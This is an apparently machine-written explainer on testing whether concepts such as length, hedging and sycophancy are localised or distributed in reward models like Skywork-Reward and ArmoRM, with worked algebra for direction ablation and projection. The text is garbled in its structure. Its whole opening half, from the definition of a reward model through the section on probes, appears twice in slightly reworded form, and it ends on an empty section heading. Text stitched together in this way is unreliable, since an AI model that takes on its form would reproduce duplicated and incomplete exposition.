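# Are Concepts in Reward Models Localised or Distributed? Testing by Ablation of Individual Directions

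## What is a reward model, and when is a concept in it localised or distributed?

A reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and a response and gives the pair a single score, the reward, as a proxy for how much people would like the response. Developers use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a stage of training in which a language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the language model to write answers that score higher. Mistakes in the scoring therefore affect how the language model writes. One well-known mistake is to favour long answers regardless of quality. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) describes language models that write more than they need to as a result.

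A concept here is a property of responses that one can vary while holding the rest fixed, such as length, hedging, formatting, correctness or agreement with the user. A concept might be localised in one identifiable place inside the network, or distributed over many places and mixed up with other concepts. Researchers test this by ablation, in which they delete one piece of the network's internal state while it runs and measure how the reward changes.

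### From text to score

Reward models are usually built from finished language models. In *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) started with two chat models, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Google's Gemma-2-27B. They replaced the final layer of each, which turns the internal state into next-word probabilities, with a new layer called the reward head, whose weights start out random.

Everything below the head is an ordinary transformer. It cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each token, the hidden state. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama models the list has 4,096 entries and passes through 32 layers. Each layer adds two things to it: the output of an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and the output of a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each token's list on its own. Since the network reads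 from left to right, only the last token's hidden state can reflect the whole response, so the head reads that one. Writing h for the final hidden state, w for a list of 4,096 learned weights and b for a constant, the reward is

r = w·h + b

where w·h means: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up.

Training uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. The Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons, turns the gap between two scores into a probability that the first response wins, σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gives to the actual preference:

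L = −log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected)

When the two responses score equally, the loss is 0.69. If the preferred response leads by two points, the loss drops to 0.13, and if it trails by two points, the loss is 2.13. Liu and colleagues tried seven other losses, and none did better on average. The constant b cancels in the subtraction, so only score differences between responses to the same prompt are meaningful. The loss also doesn't depend on why annotators preferred a response. If they preferred the longer answer more often than not, a network can lower its loss by giving longer answers higher scores, and no term in the formula encourages it to represent length separately from correctness.

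Two open models often appear in research on the internals of reward models. Skywork-Reward, built by Liu and colleagues, has one head that outputs one score. Its first release came with 81,973 training pairs, and it now has a successor, *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025). ArmoRM, built by Wang and colleagues, outputs 19 scores, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. They kept the body of an existing Llama-3 reward model frozen, fitted a linear layer to 19 kinds of human and synthetic ratings, and added a gate, a small network that takes the prompt as input and outputs 19 non-negative weights that sum to one. The gate should give safety a large weight for a prompt that invites unsafe answers, but not for a maths problem. Most of the 19 scores correlated strongly with verbosity, so Wang and colleagues subtract a multiple of the verbosity score from each, chosen to remove the correlation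 on a reference dataset.

The gate takes only the prompt as input, so the weights are fixed for any one prompt and the 19 heads add up to a single vector. ArmoRM therefore also has one reward direction at a time, but that direction changes with the prompt. The two models are not independent, because roughly 60,000 of the Skywork pairs come from a synthetic dataset that used ArmoRM's scores to label the preferred response. Agreement between them about a concept is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between models with unrelated training data.

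### Neurons, directions and subspaces

A hidden state is a list of 4,096 numbers, which we can picture as a point in a space with 4,096 axes. This literature often uses "neuron" loosely to mean one axis, or one entry in the list. A direction is an arrow of length one, and it can have a component along every axis. The dot product u·h measures how far the point h lies along the direction u. A subspace is the set of all points that can be reached by combining a few directions; two directions span a plane. The cosine between two directions measures their overlap, and is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in size, so they hardly overlap.

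Here the reward is the position of the final hidden state h along w, up to scale and a constant. Moving h at right angles to w does not change the reward, so h can hold a great deal of information that does not affect it.

The same is not true of earlier layers, whose output is still processed by later ones. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026), a single-author preprint with a software library for examining the internals of reward models, applied w to the hidden states of earlier layers to see when the gap between preferred and rejected responses appears. In Skywork, the gap reached half its final size only after about 90% of the layers. In ArmoRM, it did so earlier, at 64 to 78% depending on the type of pair, and the point varied a lot from pair to pair.

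*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) calls a basis "privileged" when something in the architecture singles out its axes. Inside an MLP, a non-linear function acts on each entry separately, which makes concepts more likely to line up with single neurons. The hidden state that runs between layers has no such step. Rotating it and adjusting the surrounding weights to compensate would change the axes but not the network's behaviour, so there is no reason to expect any single entry of the hidden state to represent a particular concept.

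### Local and distributed codes

The argument over where a neural network stores its concepts is much older than reward models. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart took the distributed side in *Parallel Distributed Processing* (1986). Bau (2024) summarises their view in the lecture notes *Geometry of Distributed Representations*: all neurons store the information together, each neuron helps encode many concepts, and this cooperation cannot be reduced to the work of individual units. They also saw a drawback. If one group of neurons encodes a point's x and another its y, and the network has to hold two points at once, there is no way to determine from the code which x belongs to which y.

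In 1989, the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe used coloured shapes to illustrate the range between local and dense codes. Olah (2023) uses the same example in *Distributed Representations*. Suppose there are four colours and four shapes. A local code uses sixteen neurons, one for each combination. A semi-local code uses four neurons for colour and four for shape, so a green square activates two of them. A dense code numbers the sixteen combinations in binary and uses only four neurons, none of which represents anything on its own. Thorpe's semi-distributed code also represents colour and shape separately, but each colour or shape is a pattern over several neurons. For example, neurons A and B together represent green, and D and E together represent square.

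Olah thinks that placing Thorpe's codes on a single scale from local to distributed obscures two unrelated strategies, composition and superposition. Composition describes an object by combining independent parts, such as a colour and a shape. Superposition represents more items in a set of neurons than there are neurons. The two strategies compete for the same activation patterns, because a code that allows every combination of parts leaves no patterns free for extra items. Olah also mentions, but sets aside as trivial, a code that looks distributed only because its axes have been rotated.

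A concept that touches all 4,096 neurons may still lie along one direction, which matters for ablation. Removing neurons one at a time would then make the concept look spread across the whole network, while removing that one direction would end its effect on the reward. Here, a concept is localised if removing one or a few directions ends its effect on the reward, and distributed if no small set of directions accounts for that effect.

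### Superposition and the linear representation hypothesis

Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition by training small networks to compress five features of differing importance into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were active most of the time, the networks stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When features were absent 80% of the time, the networks stored four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, they stored all five, in directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

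In the pentagon, neighbouring features' directions are 72 degrees apart, a cosine of 0.31, so whenever one feature is active its neighbours appear slightly active too. This interference is tolerable because rare features seldom occur together and a non-linear step filters out small values. High-dimensional spaces can hold many more features with little interference, since the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. But because these directions are not exactly perpendicular, deleting one feature's direction also removes a small part of others.

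It is less clear how far this applies to large models. Elhage and colleagues were unsure what to generalise from their toy networks. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still call superposition a hypothesis for language models. They also point out that neurons can respond to several unrelated concepts even when there are enough neurons for each concept to have its own.

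The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that a concept corresponds to a direction. In Barez and colleagues' operational version, adding the direction to the hidden state changes behaviour in the matching way, and the hidden state's component along that direction roughly measures how strongly the concept is present. The strong version of the hypothesis covers all concepts, and the weak version covers some. The evidence favours the weak version. *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (2024) reports circular representations in language models. A circle needs two dimensions, so removing one direction still leaves a position along the other.

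Park, Choe and Veitch gave the hypothesis its best-known formal treatment in 2024. They define a concept as a change, such as from "man" to "woman", and call two concepts causally separable if each can vary freely without the other, as language and gender can. Separable concepts should be at right angles, but they often aren't under the ordinary dot product, so Park and co-authors redefine right angles by correcting the dot product with the inverse covariance of the model's output word vectors. Bau suspects gaps in the assumptions behind some of their proofs, though he says the correction seems to separate concepts well in their experiments.

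The choice of angle matters. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that there is a family of linear representation hypotheses, which differ in which representations they treat as the same. The correction that Park and co-authors use does not transfer directly to reward models, because it requires the output layer's matrix of word vectors, which builders of reward models discard. Nadaf, for example, measures overlap with the ordinary cosine.

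### Readable, used, exclusive

People who say that a reward model "has a length direction" may mean that one can read length from the hidden state, that the reward depends on it, or that the direction carries only length. One of these can easily be true without the others.

To read a concept from hidden states, researchers train a simple classifier called a probe to predict it. A successful probe shows that the information is there, but not that the model uses it. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, compare this to throwing block letters into a pond, where good enough instruments could recover the word from the ripples even though the pond makes no use of it. Similarly, a probe for "red" works perfectly on Thorpe's local code by adding up the neurons for red circle, red square and so on, although the code has no separate place for red.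 In a reward model, the gap between what a probe can read and what the model uses can be very wide, because the head ignores everything at right angles to w.

Whether the reward depends on a concept is a causal question, and geometry alone can mislead. Nadaf extracted directions for six concepts from contrasting pairs of responses and measured their cosines with Skywork's w. All six were positive, from 0.25 for hedging to 0.34 for agreement, with verbosity at 0.32 and confidence at 0.26, so even the near opposites confidence and hedging both point towards higher reward. Yet when Nadaf had the same model score pairs of actual responses, the longer, more confident and more sycophantic versions scored lower. Two or three pairs per concept are far too few to trust the sizes of these differences, but their signs disagree with the cosines for all three concepts. My best reading is that all six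 cosines are positive because the extracted directions share some general ingredient of good answers.

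## What is a reward model, and when is a concept in it localised or distributed?

A reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and a response and gives them a single score, the reward, as a proxy for how much people would like the response. Developers use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a stage of training in which a language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the language model to write answers that score higher. The language model therefore picks up the reward model's mistakes. One well-known mistake is favouring long answers regardless of quality. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, describe language models that write more than they need to as a result.

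A concept here is a property of responses that one can vary while holding the rest fixed, such as length, hedging, formatting, correctness or agreement with the user. Each concept might be localised in one identifiable place inside the network, or distributed over many places and mixed with other concepts. To test this, researchers use ablation, which means they delete one piece of the network's internal state while it runs and measure how the reward changes.

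### From text to score

A reward model is usually built from a finished language model. In *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) started with two chat models, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Google's Gemma-2-27B. They replaced each model's final layer, which turns the internal state into next-word probabilities, with a new layer called the reward head, whose weights start out random.

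Everything below the head is an ordinary transformer. It cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each token, the hidden state. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama models the list has 4,096 entries and passes through 32 layers. Each layer adds two things to it: the output of an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and the output of a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each token's list on its own. Since the network reads from left to right, only the last token's hidden state can reflect the whole response, so the head reads that one. Writing h for the final hidden state, w for a list of 4,096 learned weights and b for a constant, the reward is

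r = w·h + b

where w·h means: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up.

Training uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. The Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons, turns the gap between two scores into a probability that the first response wins, σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gives to the actual preference:

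L = −log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected)

The loss is 0.69 when the two responses score equally, 0.13 when the preferred response leads by two points, and 2.13 when it trails by two. Liu and colleagues tried seven other losses, and none did better on average. The constant b cancels in the subtraction, so only score differences between responses to the same prompt are meaningful. The loss also doesn't depend on why annotators preferred a response. If they usually preferred the longer answer, training can lower the loss by raising the scores of long answers, and no term in the loss requires the model to represent length separately from correctness.

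Research on the internals of reward models often uses two open models, Skywork-Reward and ArmoRM. Skywork-Reward has one head, which outputs a single score. Its first release came with 81,973 training pairs, and a successor, *Skywork-Reward-V2*, appeared in 2025. ArmoRM outputs 19 scores, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. To build it, Wang and colleagues froze the body of an existing Llama-3 reward model, fitted a linear layer to 19 kinds of rating from eight datasets, and added a gate, a small network that takes the prompt and outputs 19 non-negative weights that sum to one. The gate should give safety more weight for a prompt that invites unsafe answers than for a maths problem. Most of the 19 scores correlated strongly with verbosity, so Wang and colleagues subtract a multiple of the verbosity score from each, chosen to make the correlation zero on a reference dataset.

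The gate depends only on the prompt, so for any one prompt the weights are fixed and the 19 heads add up to a single vector. ArmoRM therefore also has one reward direction for each prompt, but that direction changes between prompts. The two models are also not independent, because roughly 60,000 of the Skywork pairs come from a synthetic collection that used ArmoRM's scores to label the preferred response. Similar results for a concept in both models are therefore weaker evidence than similar results in models with unrelated training data.

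### Neurons, directions and subspaces

A hidden state can be pictured as a point in a space with 4,096 axes. In this literature, "neuron" often loosely means one of these axes, or one entry in the hidden state. A direction is a vector of length one, and it can have nonzero components on all 4,096 axes. The dot product u·h measures how far the hidden state h lies along the direction u. A subspace is the set of all weighted sums of a few directions, so two non-parallel directions span a plane. The cosine between two directions measures their overlap, and is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in absolute value, so they hardly overlap.

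In this picture, the reward is the position of h along w, up to scale and a constant, so moving h at right angles to w does not change the reward. The final hidden state can therefore hold much information that does not affect it.

Earlier layers are harder to interpret because later layers still change the hidden states. In *reward-lens*, a single-author preprint that presents a software library for examining the internals of reward models, Nadaf (2026) applied w to the hidden states of earlier layers to see where the gap between preferred and rejected responses appears. In Skywork, the gap reached half its final size only after about 90% of the layers. In ArmoRM, it reached that point earlier, after 64 to 78% of the layers depending on the type of pair, with a lot of variation between individual pairs.

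It also matters whether the basis is "privileged", which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) defines as having axes that something in the architecture singles out. Inside an MLP, a non-linear function acts on each entry separately, which encourages concepts to line up with single neurons. The hidden state that runs between layers has no such step. One could rotate it, rotate the surrounding weights to compensate, and have an equivalent network with different axes, so there is no reason to expect any single entry of the hidden state to mean anything in particular.

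### Local and distributed codes

The debate over where a network stores its concepts is much older than reward models. In *Parallel Distributed Processing* (1986), Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart argued that concepts are distributed. According to Bau's lecture notes, *Geometry of Distributed Representations* (2024), they held that all neurons store information together, that each neuron helps encode many concepts, and that this cooperation cannot be reduced to the work of individual units. Hinton and his colleagues also recognised a drawback. If one group of neurons encodes a point's x coordinate and another encodes its y coordinate, a network holding two points at once cannot represent which x belongs to which y.

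In 1989 the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe used coloured shapes to illustrate codes between fully local and fully distributed, an example that Olah (2023) takes up in *Distributed Representations*. With four colours and four shapes, a local code uses one neuron for each of the sixteen combinations. A semi-local code has four neurons for colour and four for shape, so a green square activates two of them. A dense code numbers the combinations in binary and needs only four neurons, none of which means anything alone. Thorpe's semi-distributed code also keeps colour and shape separate, but represents each colour or shape as a pattern over several neurons. For example, neurons A and B together mean green, and D and E together mean square.

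Olah thinks there are two quite different strategies, composition and superposition, behind what seem to be steps in Thorpe's codes on one scale from local to distributed. Composition describes an object by combining independent parts, such as a colour and a shape. Superposition represents more items in a set of neurons than there are neurons. There is a trade-off between the two, because a code that allows every combination of parts has no unused patterns in which to store anything extra. Olah sets aside as trivial a code that looks distributed only because its axes have been rotated.

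The rotated code matters for ablation because a concept that touches all 4,096 neurons may still lie along one direction. Removing neurons one at a time would then suggest that the concept is spread over the whole network, while removing that one direction would end its effect on the reward. We call a concept localised if removing one or a few directions ends its effect on the reward, and distributed if no small set of directions accounts for that effect.

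### Superposition and the linear representation hypothesis

Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in networks small enough for their features to be drawn. They trained one network to compress five features of differing importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were active most of the time, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When features were absent 80% of the time, it stored four as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon.

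Neighbouring corners of a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, a cosine of 0.31, so whenever one feature is active its neighbours appear slightly active too. This interference does limited harm, because rare features seldom occur together and a non-linear step filters out small values. High-dimensional spaces can hold many more features with little interference, because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. But since these directions are not exactly perpendicular, deleting one feature's direction also removes a small part of others.

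It is less clear how far this applies to large models, and the toy-model paper expresses uncertainty about which of its results generalise. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, still calls superposition a hypothesis for language models. It also points out that neurons can respond to several unrelated concepts even when there are enough neurons for each concept to have its own.

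The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that a concept corresponds to a direction in a model's hidden state. In Barez and colleagues' operational version, adding the direction to the hidden state changes behaviour in the matching way, and the component along it measures roughly how strongly the concept is present. The strong version of the hypothesis covers all concepts and the weak version only some, and the evidence favours the weak one. *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (2024) reports circular representations in language models. A circle needs two dimensions, so removing one direction still leaves a position along the other.

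Park, Choe and Veitch gave the hypothesis an influential formal treatment in 2024. They define a concept as a change, such as from "man" to "woman", and call two concepts causally separable if each can vary freely without the other, as with changes of language and gender. Separable concepts should be at right angles, but they often aren't under the ordinary dot product. They therefore redefine the right angle by correcting the dot product with the inverse covariance of the model's output word vectors. Bau suspects gaps in the assumptions behind some of their proofs, but he agrees that the correction seems to separate concepts well in their experiments.

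The choice of angle matters. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that there is a family of linear representation hypotheses, which differ in which representations they treat as the same. The covariance correction does not transfer directly to reward models, because it needs the word vectors of the output layer, which builders of reward models remove. Nadaf, for example, measures overlap with the ordinary cosine.

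### Readable, used, exclusive

People who say that a reward model "has a length direction" may mean that one can read length from the hidden state, that the reward depends on it, or that the direction carries only information about length. One of these claims can easily be true while another is false.

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a concept from hidden states. A successful probe shows that the information is there. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. With good enough instruments one could work out the word from the ripples, but this hardly shows that the pond represents it. Similarly, a probe for "red" works perfectly on Thorpe's local code by adding up the neurons for red circle, red square and so on, although the code has no separate place for red. In a reward model, the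 gap between what a probe can read and what affects the reward can be very wide, because the head discards everything at right angles to w.

Whether the reward depends on the concept is a causal question, and geometry alone can mislead. Nadaf extracted directions for six concepts from contrasting pairs of responses and measured their cosines with Skywork's w. All six were positive, from 0.25 for hedging to 0.34 for agreement, with verbosity at 0.32 and confidence at 0.26. The confidence and hedging directions therefore both point towards higher reward, although the concepts are near opposites. Yet on pairs of actual responses, Skywork scored the longer, the more confident and the more sycophantic versions lower. There were only two or three pairs per concept, far too few to trust the sizes of the differences, but their signs disagreed with the cosines every time. Perhaps the extracted directions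 share some general feature of good answers that has little to do with their labels.

The preprint also reports adding each direction to the hidden state in increasing doses. Skywork's reward rises linearly with the dose, and Nadaf seems too generous in taking this as a strong sign that the concept is locally a linear direction. If the vector is added just before the head, the reward is w·(h + αv), which is linear in α for any v. This would also explain why the slope is between 2.8 and 2.95 times the cosine with w for all six concepts. Testing whether ordinary responses move the reward through a direction requires removing it, since adding it shows only that it can move the reward.

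Exclusivity is the hardest to establish. Park and co-authors' definition, as *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) restates it, includes exclusivity under the name causal selectivity. It requires that moving along a concept's direction leave the probability of other, separable concepts unchanged. Skywork seems unlikely to meet this requirement, since Nadaf found cosines of 0.53 to 0.92 between its directions for helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity, where chance would give about 0.016. Part of that overlap may come from the data, because preferred answers to all kinds of prompt have things in common. Either way, deleting the verbosity direction also removes a good share of the other three.

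### Spread out or shared

A concept can be hard to remove cleanly because it is spread across many directions, or because it shares a direction with something else. The following made-up example illustrates the difference.

In a middle layer of a hypothetical small reward model, long prose answers shift the hidden state one unit along axis 1, long code answers one unit along axis 2, and long lists one unit along axis 3. Later layers add one point of reward if any of these three components is above zero. They also add one point for correctness, which is represented only on axis 4. Zeroing axis 1 removes the length bonus for prose but leaves it for code and lists. Removing the average length shift, which runs diagonally between the three axes, leaves a long prose answer with two thirds of a unit on axis 1, so it still earns the bonus. Length is distributed in this model because removing the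 bonus for all three kinds of answer requires zeroing all three axes. Doing so leaves the reward for correctness unchanged, since length and correctness share no axis.

Now suppose length has a single direction, (1, 0), correctness points along (0.6, 0.8), and the reward weights are (1, 0.5). Length is worth 1 point, and correctness is worth 0.6 + 0.4 = 1 point. Zeroing the first coordinate removes the length bonus entirely, but it also reduces correctness to (0, 0.8), which is worth 0.4 points. Length is localised here, but it is entangled with correctness, so removing it also removes more than half of the reward for being right.

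| How the model encodes length | Average length bonus after removing one direction | Reward for correctness once the length bonus is gone |
|---|---|---|
| One direction of its own | 0 | 1 |
| Three directions of its own | 0.67 (one axis removed) | 1 |
| One direction, shared with correctness | 0 | 0.4 |

Removing more directions helps when a concept is distributed, but each additional direction risks more collateral damage when the concept is entangled. A real concept can be both distributed and entangled.

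The example uses a middle layer because, at the final hidden state, removing one direction is always enough to make an effect disappear. Removing w there gives every response a score of b, but this doesn't show that length, hedging and correctness are all localised in w. Even if a concept has a large subspace to itself, removing only the part of w that lies in that subspace eliminates the concept's effect on the score, because the linear head uses only the hidden state's component along w. Finding that a bias "disappears" after one deletion at the last layer is therefore little evidence that the bias is localised, unless the finding comes with a measurement of what survived.

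### What hangs on the answer

If a bias sits in a direction of its own, an engineer can delete that direction from the hidden state, or subtract it from w, and so correct the reward model without retraining it. Liu and colleagues instead used training data to counter such biases. They included 8,504 pairs from OffsetBias, a dataset built for this purpose, in which the rejected response looks well-formed but contains errors. ArmoRM's verbosity penalty adjusts the output scores, but it holds on average over one reference dataset, so it gives little assurance for unusual prompts. Deleting a direction would be quicker than changing the data and more targeted than the penalty, provided the direction is the right one. If the direction for length bias also encodes correctness, deleting it makes the reward model less sensitive to correctness too. Most of the bias remains if the deleted direction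 is only one of many that encode it. Nadaf proposes an edit of this kind for Skywork, with the agreement direction as a candidate, but has not run it, and leaves open whether a language model trained against the edited reward model would stop exploiting the bias.

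## What does ablating one direction compute?

Neuroscientists often infer what a brain region does from what patients or animals can no longer do after it is damaged. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), a theoretical paper on explaining neural networks, compares ablation to these lesion studies. If damaging one part of a network impairs a behaviour, that part was probably involved in producing it.

Ablating a direction v in a reward model means removing the hidden state's component along v at some layer while the model processes a prompt and a response. The remaining layers then run as usual and produce a new reward. The difference between this reward and the one from an unmodified run is the effect of v on the reward for that response. The result depends heavily on how one chooses v, what replaces the removed component, and which rewards one compares.

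### Choosing the direction

The simplest choice of v is a single neuron. Then v has a 1 in one position and zeros elsewhere, and v·h is that entry of the hidden state. This choice needs no data about any concept.

A difference-of-means direction starts from the concept instead. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, a study of biases in five reward models, built such directions from pairs of answers to the same question. For hedging, one answer began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" and the other gave the same answer flatly. For length, they had a language model rewrite correct solutions to school maths problems more verbosely, which raised the average from 171 to 477 words. They recorded the final hidden state at the last token of every answer and computed

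v = (m₊ − m₋) / |m₊ − m₋|

where m₊ is the mean hidden state of the answers with the concept, m₋ is the mean of those without it, and the division gives v a length of one.

Both answers in a pair share a question, so the subtraction largely cancels the question's contribution. It does not cancel anything else that changes along with the concept. For example, the verbose rewrites also contain more explanation, so a "length" direction built from them may partly encode thoroughness. A hedging direction built from one template could encode little more than the template's opening words, but Fein and colleagues have some evidence against this. They removed the hedging direction and looked at 257 cases in a general benchmark where the preferred response changed. A language model rated the newly preferred responses as more uncertain, 3.29 against 2.40 on a ten-point scale.

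One could also train a linear classifier to detect the concept and use its weight vector as v. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (Jalal-Kamali, 2026) compares the two approaches in Llama-3.3-70B, a chat model rather than a reward model. On unseen prompts, both methods were about equally good at separating those that led the model to ask a clarifying question from those it answered directly. But the classifier's direction depended more on which prompts it was fitted to. When each method was fitted to two different sets of 50 prompts, the two difference-of-means directions had a cosine similarity of 0.82, and the two classifier directions only 0.29. With 50 examples in 8,192 dimensions, very many directions separate the classes, and training may find one that the model hardly uses. Ablating that direction could then fail to remove the concept even if the concept is localised.

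### What replaces the missing component

A hidden state always has some component along v, even if it is zero, so removing the old value means choosing a new one. If a is the new value, the edited hidden state is

h′ = h − (v·h)v + av

The common variants of ablation differ only in a.

| Variant | New value a along v |
|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 |
| Mean ablation | the average of v·h over a dataset |
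| Resample ablation | v·h from another input, drawn at random |
| Counterfactual ablation | v·h from an edited version of the same input |
| Optimal ablation | the constant that changes the model's outputs least on average |

Zero ablation of a direction is also known as projection. It often comes with a strength α:

h′ = h − α(v·h)v

Setting α = 1 removes the component along v, and α = 0.5 removes half of it. Above 1, the component returns with the opposite sign, so raising α further does not make the ablation more thorough. Fein and colleagues varied α for directions that encode stated confidence ("low", "medium" or "high"). In one model, Skywork-Qwen-8B, the confidence statement the model scored highest initially had a correlation of 0.18 with whether it had picked the right answer. The correlation rose to 0.33 at α = 0.5 and 0.39 at α = 1, then dropped to 0.01 at α = 1.5.

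*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) explains why the choice of a matters. Replacing a component deletes information about the input, which is the harm the experimenter wants to measure, but it can also do harm by inserting false information, which Li and Janson call spoofing. For example, if v·h is normally between 8 and 10, setting it to zero gives later layers a value they never received in training, rather than just withholding information. Nadaf likewise warns that zero ablation produces unnatural hidden states.

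Spoofing can account for most of the measured effect. Li and Janson ablated attention heads and MLP blocks in the language model GPT-2-small, on sentences where the model had to fill in the right name. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 18% as much as resample ablation and 33% as much as mean ablation. All four methods completely erase the component's information about the input, so the extra damage must come from the replacement value. These percentages are for whole components of a language model and may be quite different for single directions in a reward model. Still, I would not treat a large effect from zero ablation in a middle layer as a measure of importance without at least trying mean ablation too.

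Optimal ablation requires a separate search for the best constant for each component, and even that constant may slightly distort the computation in later layers. Counterfactual ablation keeps the hidden state more realistic, since it can replace a hedged answer's component with the one from the same answer without the hedge. This is activation patching restricted to one direction. However, the replacement depends on the input, so it may preserve some of the information that the experimenter meant to remove.

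### At the last layer

Immediately before the reward head, the effect of projection follows from two lines of algebra. The original reward is r = w·h + b. After projecting out v it is

r′ = w·(h − (v·h)v) + b = w·h − (v·h)(w·v) + b

so the reward falls by

r − r′ = (v·h)(w·v)

The first factor is how far this response lies along v, and the second is how strongly the head weights v. The ablation has no effect if either factor is zero, and it raises the reward if they have opposite signs.

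Define w′ = w − (w·v)v, which is the reward head with its component along v removed. Then w′·h + b is exactly r′, so removing v from every hidden state is equivalent to editing the head once. In ArmoRM, the effective w changes with the prompt, so the effect of removing v does too. Nadaf's software approximates w with the average of the 19 heads' weight vectors, which is reasonable for overall trends but not for any particular prompt.

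In a toy model with w = (2, 1, 0) and b = 0, a response with h = (3, 4, 5) gets a reward of 6 + 4 + 0 = 10.

| Axis removed | v·h | w·v | Reward lost | Reward left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The hidden state is largest along axis 3, but removing that axis doesn't change the reward, even if it clearly encodes hedging, because it is at right angles to w. The test shows only what the head uses, so it can't detect whether earlier layers used hedging to compute the values on axes 1 and 2. *Causal Abstraction* makes a similar point about ablation at any layer, which can establish whether a model uses a concept but doesn't describe how.

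Ablating a difference-of-means direction removes the average reward gap between answers with and without the concept, whether or not the concept is localised, so the gap's disappearance is not evidence of localisation. Before the ablation, the average gap is w·(m₊ − m₋). Since v points along m₊ − m₋, projecting it out makes the two means equal, and the gap becomes zero on the examples that supplied the direction. Fresh examples from the same template will have nearly the same means as the original ones, so the gap will nearly vanish there too.

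Ablating the difference-of-means direction can reduce the average reward change to zero without reducing the average size of the change in individual pairs. Suppose hedging shifts the hidden state by (1, 1) in one pair and by (1, −1) in another, with w = (1, 1). The reward changes by 2 points in the first pair and 0 in the second, an average of 1. The difference-of-means direction is axis 1. Removing it leaves changes of +1 and −1, which average zero, but hedging still moves the reward by a point in each pair. If only the average were reported, the ablation would look completely successful. The average absolute change is more accurate because it is 1 both before and after ablation, which shows that hedging still affects the reward.

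### A fixed shift is not a projection

It is easy to confuse projecting out a direction with subtracting a concept's vector from every hidden state. At a linear head these do very different things. Subtracting a fixed vector c from every response gives

w·(h − c) + b = r − w·c

The term w·c is the same for all responses, so it shifts every reward by the same amount and doesn't change any ranking. Projection subtracts (v·h)v, which is larger for responses that lie further along v, so it can reverse a ranking.

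Suppose the toy model also scores a second response, with hidden state (5, 1, 2). Its reward is 11, one point higher than the first response's. Subtracting (1, 0, 0) from both hidden states gives rewards of 8 and 9, so the second response still leads by one point. Projecting out axis 1 instead gives 4 and 1, so the first response leads by three.

Zero and mean ablation also give the same reward differences at the head, because mean ablation projects out v and then adds the same vector back to every response. In the toy example, the mean along axis 1 is 4, so the rewards become 12 and 9, and the first response still scores three higher. Resample ablation gives the same difference on average, but separate random draws for the two responses add noise and can flip the ranking of individual pairs. With ArmoRM, these results hold among responses to the same prompt, since w is then fixed. They fail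 in earlier layers, because later layers can process the same shift differently for different responses.

### Removing several directions together

If a concept lies along several directions, projecting them out one after another may not remove them all if they aren't orthogonal. For example, if v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (1, 1), projecting v₁ out of h leaves (0, 1). Projecting v₂ out of that leaves (−0.48, 0.36), which has a component along v₁ again.

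The Gram–Schmidt procedure avoids this by making the directions perpendicular first. Keep v₁, subtract from v₂ its component along v₁, and rescale what is left to length one. Here that gives u₂ = (0, 1). With more directions, each new one loses its components along all the earlier ones. Projection then subtracts all of them at once:

h′ = h − Σₖ α(uₖ·h)uₖ

Fein and colleagues do this when they remove several biases together. They also do it for answer position, using a set of directions for options A to D.

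The order of removal changes how much of the effect each direction seems to account for, but not the final result, since either order removes the same subspace. In the example, let w = (2, 1), so that the reward is 3. Removing v₁ first lowers the reward by 2, and removing the remainder of v₂ then lowers it by 1. Removing v₂ first lowers it by 2.8, and removing the remainder of v₁ then lowers it by only 0.2. A claim that one of several overlapping directions accounts for most of a bias is therefore incomplete without a list of the directions already removed.

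### Why earlier layers are not additive

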